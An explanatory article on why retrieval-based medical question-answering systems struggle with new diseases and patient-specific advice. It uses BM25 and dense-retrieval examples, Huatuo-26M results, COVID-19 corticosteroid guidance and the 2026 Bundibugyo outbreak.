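# Why retrieval-based medical question answering struggles with emerging conditions and patient-specific advice

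## How retrieval-based medical question answering works

Medical question answering is a field of computing that tries to answer health questions directly in ordinary language, rather than return a list of pages as a search engine does. A retrieval-based system draws on a fixed collection of answers or passages that people have already written, called the answer pool. It compares each new question with the contents of the pool and either returns the closest match or bases a reply on it. This is useful in medicine because a doctor can check a stored answer before any patient reads it. However, the pool holds nothing on a disease that appeared last week, and two patients who type the same words get the same answer even when one of them is pregnant.

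*Biomedical Question Answering* (Jin, Yuan and colleagues, 2021) divides the field into five approaches, one of which uses databases of facts instead of prose. Systems that use prose mostly follow one of three designs: question matching, extraction and retrieval-augmented generation. These designs differ in how much of the final reply exists before the question is asked.

### Three designs

A question-matching system finds an earlier question that resembles the new one and returns its answer. Ben Abacha and Demner-Fushman (2019), in *A Question-Entailment Approach to Question Answering*, built such a system at the U.S. National Library of Medicine. Its answers come from MedQuAD, a collection of 47,457 question-answer pairs from twelve health websites, most of which belong to the National Institutes of Health. The researchers used templates to create the pairs from web pages. For example,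 the treatment section of a page on acromegaly, a growth-hormone disorder, became the answer to "What are the treatments for Acromegaly?"

Ben Abacha and Demner-Fushman defined resemblance between questions more precisely as *question entailment*, in which question A entails question B if any answer to B also answers A, at least in part. In one of their examples, a 75-year-old asks for the latest news on "tennitis, or ringing in the ear". That question entails the stored question "What is the latest research on Tinnitus?", so the stored answer can be used. The match ignores the patient's age, as the researchers intended. They also thought a request for cold medications for a 30-year-old woman should match a general request for cold medications. Ignoring such details is harmless as long as they would not have changed the answer.

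The system first uses a conventional search engine to pick 100 stored questions. A small statistical classifier then predicts whether the new question entails each of them, discards those that fail, and re-ranks the rest by the average of the search score and the classifier's score. The published version of *A question-entailment approach to question answering* reports results on questions that members of the public had sent to the library. The top answer was correct and complete for 11.5% of them, and at least partly correct for 25%. These results were respectable at the time. The average grade was 0.827 on a scale from 0 to 3, compared with 0.637 for the best system in a 2017 competition on the same questions. The human assessors noticed that many answers were of the right type, such as a treatment, but about the wrong topic.

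Extractive systems take their answers from documents that weren't written as answers. *Dense Passage Retrieval for Open-Domain Question Answering* (Karpukhin, Oğuz and colleagues, 2020) describes the usual two parts. A retriever narrows millions of passages to between 20 and 100, and a second model, the reader, marks the stretch of text that contains the answer. The paper used English Wikipedia, cut into about 21 million blocks of 100 words. A medical system would use guidelines, drug leaflets or journal articles instead. The reply can be shorter and more focused than a stored answer, but every word is still copied from the source text.

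Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) gives the last step to a language model, a system trained on large amounts of text that composes its reply word by word. Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, introduced the method under that name. The retriever finds a handful of passages *z* for a question *x*. The model takes in the question together with each passage and assigns a probability to each possible reply *y*. In the simpler of their two versions, the system adds up those probabilities over the retrieved passages, giving more weight to passages that the retriever scored higher:

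p(y | x) ≈ Σ p(z | x) × p(y | x, z)

Later systems usually just paste the retrieved passages into the model's input. *A Survey on Knowledge-Oriented Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) defines RAG broadly, as generation from an input enriched with retrieved outside knowledge.

RAG generates its reply, so the reply need not already exist in any document. On one set of general-knowledge questions, the system of Lewis and colleagues answered correctly in 11.8% of the cases where no retrieved passage contained the answer, while an extractive system would score zero in those cases. Designers can also update a RAG system by replacing its document collection. However, the retriever does much the same job in all three designs, and a passage it misses never reaches the language model.

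### From a question to a ranked list

Take the question "How do I stop the ringing in my ears?" and a pool of three stored answers. Before any question arrives, the system has converted every answer in the pool into a form that is quick to compare, and has saved the results in an index. The question then goes through the same kind of conversion, which engineers call encoding. The system computes a score s(q, a) for the question *q* against each candidate *a* in the pool *A*, sorts the candidates, and returns the top one:

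answer(q) = the *a* in *A* with the highest s(q, a)

The system always ranks some candidate first, so even a question about a snakebite would return one of these three answers unless the designer adds a cut-off below which the system gives no answer.

Retrieval methods differ mainly in how they compute *s*. BM25, the standard method of word matching, gives a candidate credit for every word that it shares with the question. A rare word earns more than a common one. Repeats earn less and less, so that a page cannot win by containing "ear" fifty times. A long text earns less per match, since long texts contain more words of every sort. In symbols, a word that occurs *f* times in a text of length *L* contributes

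idf × f / (f + k₁ × (1 − b + b × L / average L))

Here *idf* is the rarity weight, and *k₁* and *b* are constants that the designer sets. For a word that occurs in *n* of the *N* texts in the pool, common software computes the rarity weight as ln(1 + (N − n + 0.5) / (n + 0.5)).

Dense retrieval tries to compare the meanings of texts rather than their words. Neural networks called encoders turn each text into a list of numbers (a vector); Karpukhin and colleagues used 768 numbers per text. A passage's score is the dot product of its vector and the question's vector, which means multiplying them number by number and adding up the results. Designers train the encoders on questions, each with one passage that answers it and several that do not, and adjust the networks until the right pairs score above the wrong ones. A dense retriever can then connect "bad guy" in a question with "villain" in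 a passage, which word matching cannot do.

| Stored answer | BM25 score | Dense score |
|---|---|---|
| Tinnitus often eases with sound therapy, hearing aids or counselling. | 0 | 0.73 |
| Itchy ears often improve when people stop using cotton buds. | 0.66 | 0.39 |
| To stop a nosebleed, lean forward and pinch the nose. | 0.21 | 0.09 |

The BM25 column uses k₁ = 1.2 and ignores small words such as "the". All three answers are ten words long, so length doesn't affect the scores. "Ears" occurs in one answer and contributes 0.45, "stop" occurs in two and contributes 0.21, and "ringing" occurs in none. The answer about cotton buds scores highest, while the useful answer scores zero because it uses the medical word instead of the words in the question.

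The dense column uses invented two-number vectors, with (0.9, 0.1) for the question and (0.8, 0.1), (0.4, 0.3) and (0, 0.9) for the answers. Each score is the dot product of the question and answer vectors, so the tinnitus answer scores 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.73. The two columns are on different scales, and only the order within each column matters. Neither score measures whether an answer is true or safe for the person who asked.

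Dense retrievers do not always outperform BM25. On a set of genuine Google queries, Karpukhin and colleagues' dense retriever had a passage with the answer among its top 20 for 78.4% of questions, compared with 59.1% for BM25. BM25 did better, by 68.8% to 63.2%, on another set whose questions were written by people who had the passage in front of them and tended to reuse its words. Results in medicine are mixed, although dense retrieval ought to have an advantage there because patients seldom use the wording of a textbook.

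### Measuring a retriever

Two measures recur in this literature. Recall@k is the share of test questions for which the right answer appears among the top *k* candidates. Mean reciprocal rank (MRR) also accounts for how high the right answer ranks. It is the average, over all questions, of one divided by the rank of the first right answer. If a system ranks the right answer first for one question, fourth for another, and outside the top ten for a third, its MRR@10 is (1 + 0.25 + 0) / 3, or about 0.42.

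Both measures depend on someone deciding which answers are right. Ben Abacha and Demner-Fushman had people grade thousands of answers by hand, which is slow. To save time, most large tests count one recorded answer per question as correct and all others as wrong.

For *Applying deep matching networks to Chinese medical question answering*, He, Fu and Tu (2019) collected 63,284 questions from Chinese consultation websites, where several doctors and other users may reply to the same person. They counted the reply the asker adopted as correct. The wrong answers in each test list are the other replies to the same question, where enough exist. A second doctor's sound reply can therefore be counted as wrong if the asker adopted the first doctor's. The asker's choice is also an unreliable guide to which reply is correct because, as Jin and colleagues point out, consumers cannot judge the quality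 of medical content.

### Huatuo-26M, a pool of 26.5 million pairs

Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) introduced the largest test of this kind in *Huatuo-26M, a Large-scale Chinese Medical QA Dataset*. It contains 26,504,088 question-answer pairs. About 25.3 million are records from an online consultation site, each consisting of a patient's question and a doctor's reply. The researchers downloaded 31.7 million such records, then removed duplicates and pairs with special characters. Another 364,066 pairs came from encyclopedia entries and medical articles, whose section titles they turned into questions using templates. They also used templates to create the remaining 798,444 pairs from medical knowledge bases, which store facts as linked items (a disease, a relation, a drug). The dataset is too large to check by hand, and Li and colleagues warn that some of the medical information may be wrong.

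The researchers tested retrieval by holding back 1% of the consultation questions and asking each method to find the recorded reply in the pool. The scores, from 2023, were low. BM25 put the recorded reply in its top five for 4.91% of questions, and dense retrieval for 6.79%. DeepCT, a form of word matching in which a neural network sets each word's weight from its context, did slightly better, at 7.60%. Dense retrieval pulled well ahead of BM25 only further down the list, with the recorded reply in its top 1,000 for 42.32% of questions against 17.97%, but this matters little to a patient who reads one answer. BM25 may also have scored lower because the researchers indexed single Chinese characters instead of words.

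The 6.79% figure understates how often patients would get a usable answer, because the test counts only the recorded answer as correct. Li and colleagues found that the top-ranked answers were often informative even when the recorded one was missing, since in a pool this size many people have asked nearly the same question. For example, one parent asked how to tell whether a three-year-old who had gulped down a whole fruit sweet had really swallowed it. The dense retriever's second-ranked result was a reply to a parent whose toddler had choked on jelly. It said that the child should be fine if the jelly had gone down, but that the parent should watch the child's breathing and the colour of the face. This advice also suits the first parent, but the test scores it as an error.

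It is hard to know how often this happens, because the evidence is a handful of examples in an appendix, with no count by doctors, and not all of them are reassuring. For the parent with the sweet, the top answer was a reply about a 13-month-old who might have swallowed a curtain hook, which is a different hazard. For the question "What is biopharmaceutics?", the top answer defined biopharmacology, a related field with a similar name. Li and colleagues also observe that retrieval assumes an answer already exists and suits every patient, a problem that better scores would not fix.

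Retrieval methods have improved since 2023. *Benchmarking and Enabling Efficient Chinese Medical Retrieval via Asymmetric Encoders* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) introduced a new test for Chinese medical retrieval and a model that beat the best earlier symmetric encoders on it without slowing the search. The 2023 percentages are therefore a poor guide to what a retriever can do now, but they still show how the one-recorded-answer rule works in a very large pool.

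### Retrieval for health questions in 2025 and 2026

In 2021, Jin and colleagues described biomedical question answering as still immature and rarely used in practice. They singled out one official effort, CHIQA, a U.S. National Library of Medicine project to sort and answer the more than 90,000 requests the library receives from consumers each year. By 2025, retrieval had reached ordinary users, mostly as retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). Google places AI-written summaries with links to web pages above the results of many searches, including health searches. OpenEvidence, an American company, offers clinicians a reference assistant that cites the medical literature in its answers. General-purpose chatbots can search the web before answering a question about a symptom or a drug.

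Collections of stored answers are also used to evaluate language models, so a model that writes each reply from scratch may still be scored on how closely it matches an answer stored years earlier. *Evaluating Small Open LLMs for Medical Question Answering* (2026) takes its reference answers from 16,412 MedQuAD pairs and a separate set of 689 questions about medications. *BRIDGE* (2025), a collection of tests for language models on clinical text, includes a question entailment task in which the model must decide whether the answer to one question also answers another, wholly or in part.

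## The two assumptions: an answer is already stored, and it is the same for everyone

Alongside their retrieval results for Huatuo-26M, Li and colleagues point out that anyone who relies on retrieval assumes that every medical question already has a written answer, and that this answer is static and does not depend on the patient's background. Both assumptions sometimes fail. When COVID-19 first appeared, people knew very little about it, so there was hardly anything to store. And the right advice about a familiar condition can depend on the patient's age, sex, symptoms and complications, and on whether the symptoms are early or late.

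Li and colleagues did not measure how often this happens. Patient background seems to matter a good deal in their data, since many of the questions concern newborns, children and pregnant women, and many others come from people asking on behalf of elderly parents. Doctors often change their advice for all of these groups. The researchers add that a doctor may need to know whether a main symptom, such as pain, comes with other symptoms, and that a system might need several turns of conversation to find this out.

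### Stating the assumptions exactly

Let *q* be the question as someone typed it, *p* the patient facts (the details that can change the right answer) and *t* the date. Write c(q, p, t) for the right answer, meaning the advice that the best evidence available on date *t* supports for a patient with facts *p*. As before, *A* is the answer pool. The assumptions are then:

First assumption: c(q, p, t) is in *A*, for every *q*, *p* and *t*

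Second assumption: c(q, p, t) = c(q), for every *p* and *t*

Li and colleagues mention only the patient's background when they explain the second assumption. Their word "static" can also naturally be read as covering the date, because an answer stored in January comes back unchanged in September.

"Right" here means right given the evidence available at the time. A drug has the same effect on the lungs in January as in September, but the advice that doctors have good reason to give changes. If "right" meant whatever would in fact help the patient, the formula would mostly not need the date. But then nobody could have known some of the right answers in January, and it would be unfair to blame a system for lacking them.

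Each assumption can fail without the other. Suppose a pool of stored answers contains both "you can take this drug" and "avoid this drug in pregnancy". Every asker's right answer is in the pool, but a system given only "Can I take this drug?" cannot choose between them without asking whether the patient is pregnant. In the first weeks of an outbreak, "What causes this disease?" may have one answer for everybody, but no one has found it yet, so asking about the patient would not help.

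### The accuracy ceiling

A system that reads only *q* gives the same reply to everyone who types *q*. Its accuracy on that question is therefore the share of askers for whom the reply happens to be right. The best it can do is return the commonest right answer:

accuracy on *q* ≤ the largest value, over all answers *a*, of P(c = a | q)

Suppose 70% of the people who ask a question need answer X and 30% need answer Y. A system that always returns X is wrong for 30% of them, even if the pool contains both answers and the retriever never makes a mistake. A system that returned X at random 70% of the time and Y the rest would be right for only 58% of them (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). The system can exceed 70% only if it has information about the patient or the date.

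The ceiling for a whole set of questions is the average of the ceilings for each question, weighted by how often people ask it. If a fifth of questions split 70 to 30 between two answers and the rest have a single answer, the overall ceiling is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.7, or 94%. A developer could be satisfied with 94% and not notice that the system gives the wrong answer to 30% of the people whose circumstances matter.

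A test with one recorded answer per question hides the problem. The system that always returns X has a real accuracy of 70%, but it scores 100% if the test's designers recorded X and 0% if they recorded Y.

### Corticosteroids for COVID-19

During 2020, the right answer to the question "Should a COVID-19 patient get corticosteroids?" changed, and then came to differ between patients. Corticosteroids, such as dexamethasone, are cheap, widely available drugs that reduce inflammation.

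On 28 January 2020 the World Health Organization (WHO) published *Clinical management of severe acute respiratory infection* (2020), its first guidance on treating patients who might have the new coronavirus, adapted from a document on MERS, an older coronavirus disease. It advised clinicians not to give corticosteroids routinely for viral pneumonia outside clinical trials, unless the patient needed them for another reason. None of the evidence came from the new disease. Studies of SARS had found no survival benefit and possible harms, including bone damage and psychosis. Influenza patients on corticosteroids had died more often, but doctors tend to give these drugs to the sickest patients, who are more likely to die anyway. A later influenza study that adjusted for this found no effect on deaths, as did a similar study of MERS, though MERS patients on corticosteroids took longer to clear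 the virus.

The evidence from COVID-19 itself came from RECOVERY, a trial in British hospitals. The researchers randomly assigned 2,104 patients to dexamethasone, at 6 mg a day for up to ten days, and 4,321 to usual care. They announced preliminary results on 16 June 2020, and British practice changed the same day. Horby, Lim and colleagues (2021), in *Dexamethasone in Hospitalized Patients with Covid-19*, gave the final figures for deaths within 28 days:

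| Breathing support at the start | Share of patients | Deaths with dexamethasone | Deaths with usual care | Rate ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ventilator | 16% | 29.3% | 41.4% | 0.64 (0.51–0.81) |
| Oxygen only | 60% | 23.3% | 26.2% | 0.82 (0.72–0.94) |
| Neither | 24% | 17.8% | 14.0% | 1.19 (0.92–1.55) |
| All patients | 100% | 22.9% | 25.7% | 0.83 (0.75–0.93) |

A rate ratio below 1 favours dexamethasone, and the ratios are adjusted for age. The drug clearly reduced deaths among patients on a ventilator, and reduced them by less among patients on oxygen. Among patients on neither, more died with dexamethasone than without it. However, the confidence interval for this group includes 1, so the result is compatible with a slight benefit as well as with serious harm. The trial gave doctors no reason to use the drug in these patients, but it did not establish that the drug was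 dangerous for them.

Dexamethasone's benefit also depended on disease stage. It reduced deaths among patients who had had symptoms for more than seven days, but not among those who had fallen ill more recently. Horby and colleagues suggest that inflammation does most of the damage later in the illness, while early on the virus is still multiplying. Disease stage was partly related to breathing support, since patients on ventilators had been ill for a median of 13 days and those on no support for 6.

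RECOVERY's preliminary report led to new guidance, WHO's *Corticosteroids for COVID-19* (2020), which came out on 2 September. WHO now strongly recommended corticosteroids for patients with severe or critical COVID-19. It also advised against them for patients with non-severe illness. South Africa's health department, in *Rapid review of Corticosteroids for COVID 19* (2020), listed both recommendations with their strength: the advice for severe illness was strong and rested on moderate-certainty evidence, while the advice against treating non-severe illness was conditional and rested on low-certainty evidence. In the notation above:

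c(q, on a ventilator, January 2020) = not routinely

c(q, on a ventilator, September 2020) = yes

c(q, in hospital but not on oxygen, September 2020) = no

WHO grouped patients by severity of illness and RECOVERY by the breathing support they were getting. The groups don't match exactly, but they are close enough to set an upper limit on accuracy. If everyone in the trial had asked the question in September 2020, the right answer would have been yes for the 76% on a ventilator or oxygen and no for the other 24%. A system given only the question could be right for at most 76% of them, and would be right for 24% if its sources still contained only the January advice.

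These percentages count every mistake equally, so they are a poor guide to harm. Applying the death rates in the table to 1,000 patients with the trial's mix gives about 257 deaths if nobody receives dexamethasone, 229 if everybody does, and 220 if only those on a ventilator or oxygen do. The single answer "yes" would therefore have prevented about three-quarters as many deaths as the tailored answer. The other nine deaths are all among patients on neither a ventilator nor oxygen, for whom the difference was not statistically clear, so the true number might be zero. Returning the January answer would have led to far more avoidable deaths than answering "yes" for everyone.

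The ceiling also depends on who is asking. Most people who catch COVID-19 have mild symptoms or none. If, for example, 95% of the people asking on a public website have mild illness, the best single answer to the same question is "no", and the ceiling is 95%. That answer is wrong for the other 5%, whose lives the drug might save.

The answer has come to depend on more details since 2020. According to *Higher dose corticosteroids in hospitalised COVID-19 patients requiring ventilatory support (RECOVERY)*, low doses reduce deaths among patients who are short of oxygen, but higher doses harmed those who were short of oxygen and not yet on ventilatory support. A stored "yes" therefore also has to specify the dose.

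### Other reasons for a wrong answer

Medical systems also fail for reasons unrelated to the two assumptions. The most common of these failures is a missed retrieval, where the right answer is among the stored answers but the system ranks another above it. For example, the January guidance uses the name 2019-nCoV because the name "COVID-19" did not exist yet, so a word-matching system would not count "COVID-19" in a question as a match.

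Retrieval can miss an answer even when neither assumption has failed. Huatuo-26M's knowledge-base questions ask for a fixed fact, such as a property of a drug, so they fit the assumptions about as well as any medical question can. Yet dense retrieval put the recorded answer in its top five results for only 2.66% of them, less than half its rate for the consultation questions. Li and colleagues think this is because the knowledge-base questions are very short and require a deeper grasp of how medical terms relate to each other. A better retriever could fix that problem, but not the 24% in the corticosteroid example.

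Systems that use a language model may invent a dose or a study that appears in no source. A system that only copies text from its sources cannot do this, but it can still give WHO's January advice, word for word, to the family of a patient on a ventilator in September.

Experts sometimes disagree about the same patient on the same day. In the first half of 2020, many guidelines advised against corticosteroids for COVID-19, while China recommended them for severe cases. Doctors gave the drugs to as many as half of the patients in some groups that Horby and colleagues cite. There was no agreed value for c(q, p, t) until a trial produced one, and knowing more about the patient would not have done so.

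A stored answer may also have been wrong from the start. Li and colleagues warn that doctors on the consultation site may have made mistakes, particularly where patients left out relevant details. Some answers may be in the pool because the doctors who wrote them did not know the patient facts either.

### Questions for which the assumptions hold

Many health questions have a single stored answer. "What is a total knee replacement?" has the same answer for a man of 50 and a woman of 80, and so do most questions about anatomy, terminology or what a test measures. Encyclopedias contain many such answers. But about 96% of the question-answer pairs in Huatuo-26M are consultations, in which people often describe their own symptoms and circumstances.

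It would help to pick out the safe questions automatically. Zhang and Choi (2021), in *SituatedQA*, tried this for general-knowledge questions whose answers change with the date or place. They define the right answer relative to a context, which has a type (time or place) and a value (2017, or Tokyo). Their annotators found that up to 30% of the questions in existing collections had answers that change over time. For example, the answer to "How many seasons are there for American Horror Story?" was 9 in September 2017 and 10 two years later.

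Zhang and Choi then trained a classifier to recognise such questions from their wording alone. It was right 93.8% of the time for questions that depend on the date, about the same as people who labelled a small sample, and 80.7% of the time for those that depend on the place. They suggest using such a classifier to choose questions for systems that can give only static answers.

Doing the same for patient facts would probably be harder. Zhang and Choi left the question of *who* is asking to future work, and note that even people need background knowledge to judge whether an answer has changed. The wording of "Should a COVID-19 patient get corticosteroids?" doesn't show that the answer depends on whether the patient is receiving oxygen.

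### Longer questions and longer answers

Adding the patient's details and the date to a question makes the second assumption hold. For example, "Should a COVID-19 patient on a ventilator get corticosteroids, as of September 2020?" has a single right answer, because once *p* and *t* are part of *q*, the answer depends on *q* alone. But this makes the first assumption harder to meet, since the pool must now contain an answer for every version of the question. Ten yes-or-no patient facts produce 2¹⁰, or 1,024, versions. Many of these would share an answer, but someone still has to work out which ones do.

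The person asking also has to know which facts matter. Sun, Cohen and Salakhutdinov (2021), in *ConditionalQA*, provide some evidence on this from British government policy. They asked people who had seen only an outline of the relevant web page to write a question and a short scenario describing someone's situation. Other workers then read the whole page and found the answers. In one example, a widow asks whether she can get help with funeral costs. She can if she is arranging a funeral in the UK, but she might not get the payment if another close relative of her husband is in work. Her scenario doesn't establish either fact.

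Of the 3,427 questions in the final collection, 803 had at least one answer that held only under a condition the scenario had left open, even though the researchers had told the writers to think about the person's attributes. Sun and colleagues describe rewriting the questions to include every condition as impractical. The scenarios are invented and concern benefits and visas, so the proportion in medicine could be higher or lower. But patients, like these writers, ask their questions before they have read the guideline.

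A system can fail to use the right facts even when the question contains them. Zhang and Choi added the context to questions in plain words, such as "as of 2017" or "in Tokyo". For questions about places, this raised a retrieval-based system's accuracy from 6.1% to 25.0%. For questions about dates, it made no real difference (19.4% before and 18.6% after), although further training on such questions raised accuracy to 23.0%.

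Without any context, the same system answered as if most people were asking from a few countries. It gave the right answer 23.8% of the time for the United States and 2.9% of the time for rarely mentioned places. I expect a system that uses a pool of stored medical answers to default similarly to the kind of patient those answers mostly describe.

Updating the documents did not solve the problem either. When Zhang and Choi replaced a 2018 copy of Wikipedia with one from 2021, accuracy on questions whose answers had changed rose from 7.2% to only 11.5%, compared with 26.6% on questions whose answers had stayed the same. Systems have improved a great deal since 2021, so these figures are out of date.

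Another objection is that one stored answer can cover every case by listing the advice for each kind of patient. WHO's September 2020 guidance does this in two sentences, which is a good solution for the corticosteroid question. On any given date, such a list depends only on the question. It works as long as the cases are few and readers can tell which one is theirs, but someone at home with COVID-19 may not know their blood oxygen level, and then they can't tell which advice applies. The list also goes out of date. The September 2020 guidance could not include what the researchers later learned about higher doses.

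Retrieval also creates problems for long answers. BM25 scores each match lower in a longer text, so a complete answer can rank below a short one that covers a single case. Systems that split documents into 100-word blocks may separate a recommendation from its exceptions.

ConditionalQA tests almost exactly this solution, because a system must return every possible answer along with any conditions that the scenario leaves open. On the questions with conditional answers, the best system of 2021 scored 45.2% for the answers alone and 4.7% when the conditions also had to be right. People with little training scored 74.7% and 48.3% on a small sample, so the task is hard for people too. All the systems got their best overall scores by never giving conditions, because most of the questions needed none and adding a wrong condition lowered the score more than supplying a missing one raised it.

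Those systems are now obsolete, but researchers still use the test. *KGCaRe* (2026), which combines language models with automatically built networks of facts, uses it as one of its two benchmarks and describes the same difficulty, that the conditions are often missing from the question and scattered through the document. How well current language models follow the branches of a clinical guideline is a separate question.

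### How evaluations build the assumptions in

Researchers often test medical chatbots on lists of common questions, and their choice of questions can exclude the cases in which the second assumption fails. In *ChatGPT Responses in Hard Flaccid Syndrome*, Abdessater, Sawaya and colleagues (2026) asked ChatGPT 16 questions about a rare and poorly understood condition of the penis that has no standard treatment guideline. They left out questions that were imprecise or tailored to one patient's situation. This is a reasonable way to get questions that several specialists can grade, but it means the study could not test how well ChatGPT answers when the right answer depends on the patient.

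Three urologists graded the replies, and a fourth settled disagreements. They judged 7 of the 16 replies correct and comprehensive in the first session and 10 in the second, when the researchers repeated the same questions in new chats. No reply was completely wrong. The replies were weakest on the four questions about symptoms and their consequences, such as "Does HFS affect my sexual and reproductive health?", where none earned the top grade in the first session and one did in the second. These are arguably the questions closest to a patient's own circumstances, but four are too few to prove anything.

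The first assumption is also doubtful for this condition. Abdessater and colleagues acknowledge that accuracy is hard to grade where no agreed standard exists, and the individual urologists agreed only fairly well with one another. No solid figures exist for how many people have the condition, so ChatGPT sometimes speculated about the number.

The researchers also measured how stable the grades were and reported that 14 of the 16 replies kept the same grade. This contradicts their own counts, because the number of top grades rose from seven to ten, which requires at least three changes. In any case, stability is useful only when the right answer should stay the same.

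In *Evaluating the accuracy and relevance of ChatGPT responses to frequently asked questions*, Zhang, Liau and colleagues (2024) asked ChatGPT 50 common questions about total knee replacement. Two surgeons graded the replies, and 44 (88%) counted as accurate. The researchers gave no details about any patient and say they tested answers for the average patient, so they could not assess personal advice. They defined an accurate answer as one that was true and up to date as of June 2023.

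Zhang and colleagues asked ChatGPT, "Am I a candidate for total knee replacement?" Nobody can answer that without knowing something about the person's knee, but the reply received full marks for accuracy. Under this grading, a general account of who usually needs the operation can get full marks without telling the person who asked whether they need it. The reply to "How much weight can I put on my operated leg after total knee replacement?" got the lowest accuracy grade, 2.5 out of 5. When the researchers tried some patient-specific questions separately, ChatGPT pointed out its limits and told the patient to see a doctor. They recommend that later studies test personal advice directly.

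Both studies tested a chatbot rather than a retrieval system, but the same thing happens when researchers grade a system against stored answers, such as those in MedQuAD. Each question has one reference answer, so a reply that correctly differs for a pregnant patient can only lose marks.

ConditionalQA contains a simple fix for this. For 325 of its questions, workers took an existing question, added one of the missing conditions to the scenario, and sent it back for a new answer. A medical test could similarly include the corticosteroid question twice, once for a patient on a ventilator and once for a patient who needs no oxygen, and give credit only if both answers are right. A system that ignores the patient would score zero, instead of 100% or 50%.

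## New diseases, for which no answer is stored yet

People start asking about a new disease before anyone has time to write the answers. On 15 May 2026 the Democratic Republic of the Congo confirmed an outbreak of Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus, a rare relative of the better-known Ebola virus. WHO AFRO's *AIRA Infodemic Trends Report 1–15 May 2026* (2026), which tracks public health concerns in Africa, describes a clear peak in discussion after the announcement. People wanted to know where the disease came from, how it spreads and what to do if they fell ill. An answer pool finished in April would have contained a good deal about Ebola virus but very little about Bundibugyo virus.

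New diseases most clearly violate the first assumption, that the pool already contains a right answer to every question. This is dangerous because the system returns the answer for the most similar known disease unless a cut-off stops it.

### How the nearest known disease comes first

Take the question "Is there a drug for Bundibugyo virus disease?" and a pool of three stored answers, each ten words long:

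- For Ebola virus disease, WHO strongly recommends the drug ansuvimab.
- For Lyme disease, doctors usually prescribe antibiotics such as doxycycline.
- For a cold virus, rest and fluids are usually enough.

The Ebola answer is true but concerns a different virus, and there is no approved drug for Bundibugyo. BM25, with the same settings as in the tinnitus example, scores the stored answers on the words "drug", "Bundibugyo", "virus" and "disease". "Drug" occurs in one stored answer and contributes 0.45. "Virus" and "disease" each occur in two and contribute 0.21. The Ebola answer therefore scores 0.87, and the other two score 0.21 each.

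None of the three answers contains the word "Bundibugyo". BM25 therefore gives the word the highest possible rarity weight, 2.08 for a pool of three, but multiplies that weight by zero when scoring each answer, so the one word that makes the Ebola answer wrong has no effect on that answer's score.

A cut-off seems the obvious remedy. The table shows how the same Ebola answer scores for three questions:

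| Question | Score of the Ebola answer | Does the answer apply? |
|---|---|---|
| Is there a drug for Ebola virus disease? | 1.32 | Yes |
| Is there a drug for Bundibugyo virus disease? | 0.87 | No |
| Which medicine works for Ebola? | 0.45 | Yes |

A cut-off of 1 prevents the mistake about Bundibugyo, but it also rejects the third question, which the stored answer would have settled. A cut-off of 0.4 accepts all three. No cut-off accepts the two questions that the stored answer fits and also rejects the one about Bundibugyo.

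Dense retrieval would do better on the third question, since it can connect "medicine" with "drug", but it is not much better at detecting that an answer doesn't apply. The usual training objective depends only on the differences between the scores of passages for the same question, so adding ten to every score for one question would not affect it. A given score can therefore mean an excellent match for one question and a poor match that merely outscores the others for another. A passage about Ebola virus disease is also close in meaning to a question about Bundibugyo, because the two viruses are related and the precautions are much the same. The passage can score highly for this reason, even though the choice of drug depends on how the viruses differ.

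A designer could block any answer that leaves out the disease named in the question. This would be easy to add and would prevent the error in the example, but it works only if people know the disease's name. According to WHO's fact sheet on Ebola, the early symptoms resemble those of malaria and typhoid, so many people will describe a fever instead of naming a virus. The name can also be ambiguous. WHO uses "Ebola disease" for the whole group of illnesses and "Ebola virus disease" for the one caused by Ebola virus. Someone near the Congolese outbreak who asks "Is there an Ebola vaccine?" probably means a vaccine against the virus spreading there, but a stored "yes" about a different virus that causes Ebola disease would still pass the name check.

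Doctors also reason from the nearest known disease when a new one appears. WHO based its first COVID-19 guidance on MERS, but it could explain where the evidence came from and decide which parts to apply to the new disease. A retrieval system that returns the stored Ebola answer presents an analogy as if it were a finding about the patient's own disease.

### Unknown, missing and conflicting answers

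A pool can lack a usable answer because nobody knows it, nobody has added it, or the early reports disagree. The system should reply differently in each case.

When nobody knows the answer, searching more documents won't help. The system should say that the answer is unknown as of a given date and pass on any advice that doesn't depend on it. This is easiest when an expert has already written that the answer is unknown, because the system can retrieve that statement like any other answer. For example, BMJ Best Practice's *Current 2026 Bundibugyo virus outbreak* (2026), a reference page for clinicians, states that there are no data on whether maftivimab, an antibody that acts against the virus in the laboratory, works in people.

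If the answer exists elsewhere, the system should say that its own sources don't cover the disease, not that nobody knows, and then search more widely or direct the person to a health authority. The lasting remedy is to add the answer to those sources. Community Engagement Hub's *Frequently asked questions about Bundibugyo virus disease (BVD)* (2026) supplied some answers within weeks of the outbreak's announcement. According to one entry, people can recover, getting care quickly matters, and BVD has no approved drug, unlike the disease caused by the Zaire species (the older name for Ebola virus).

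Even when an answer is stored, a system may miss it. In the English version, the question reads "Can MVB be cured?", using an abbreviation that seems to be left over from the French, while the answers use "BVD". If someone typed "Can BVD be cured?", a system that compares the words of questions would not match the disease name.

When reports conflict, the system should give each one with its source and date, and explain where they disagree. Returning only the top-ranked report hides the disagreement, and the ranking depends more on wording than on how well supported each report is.

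Retrieval scores do not distinguish an unanswered research question from a badly indexed leaflet. Both can produce the same low score, or the same misleadingly high one, so someone has to judge the state of the evidence.

### Question answering during COVID-19

BioASQ, a competition for biomedical question-answering systems that began in 2012, normally uses questions with widely accepted answers. *BioASQ Synergy* (Krithara, Nentidis and colleagues, 2024) describes a version for open questions about COVID-19, in which people judged the evidence.

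Fourteen experts took part over three runs, the first of which began in December 2020. Each run had four rounds, two weeks apart. An expert posed a question, and the competing systems first returned only documents and short extracts from a collection of coronavirus research. The expert marked the relevant ones. The question became "ready to be answered" only when the expert thought the material was sufficient, and the systems could then submit answers in the next round. The experts graded the answers, the systems received the grades, and the process continued with an updated collection. An expert could close a question once its answer was complete and unlikely to change.

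| Run | Questions ready in round 2 | Questions ready in round 4 |
|---|---|---|
| First | 53 of 113 (47%) | 86 of 113 (76%) |
| Second | 10 of 90 (11%) | 33 of 63 (52%) |
| Third | 25 of 70 (36%) | 47 of 64 (73%) |

The share of questions with enough evidence rose steeply in four weeks. New research is one reason, but the systems also had more chances to find existing papers, and the set of questions changed as experts closed some of them. The counts therefore do not show how many answers were unknown at first and how many were hard to find.

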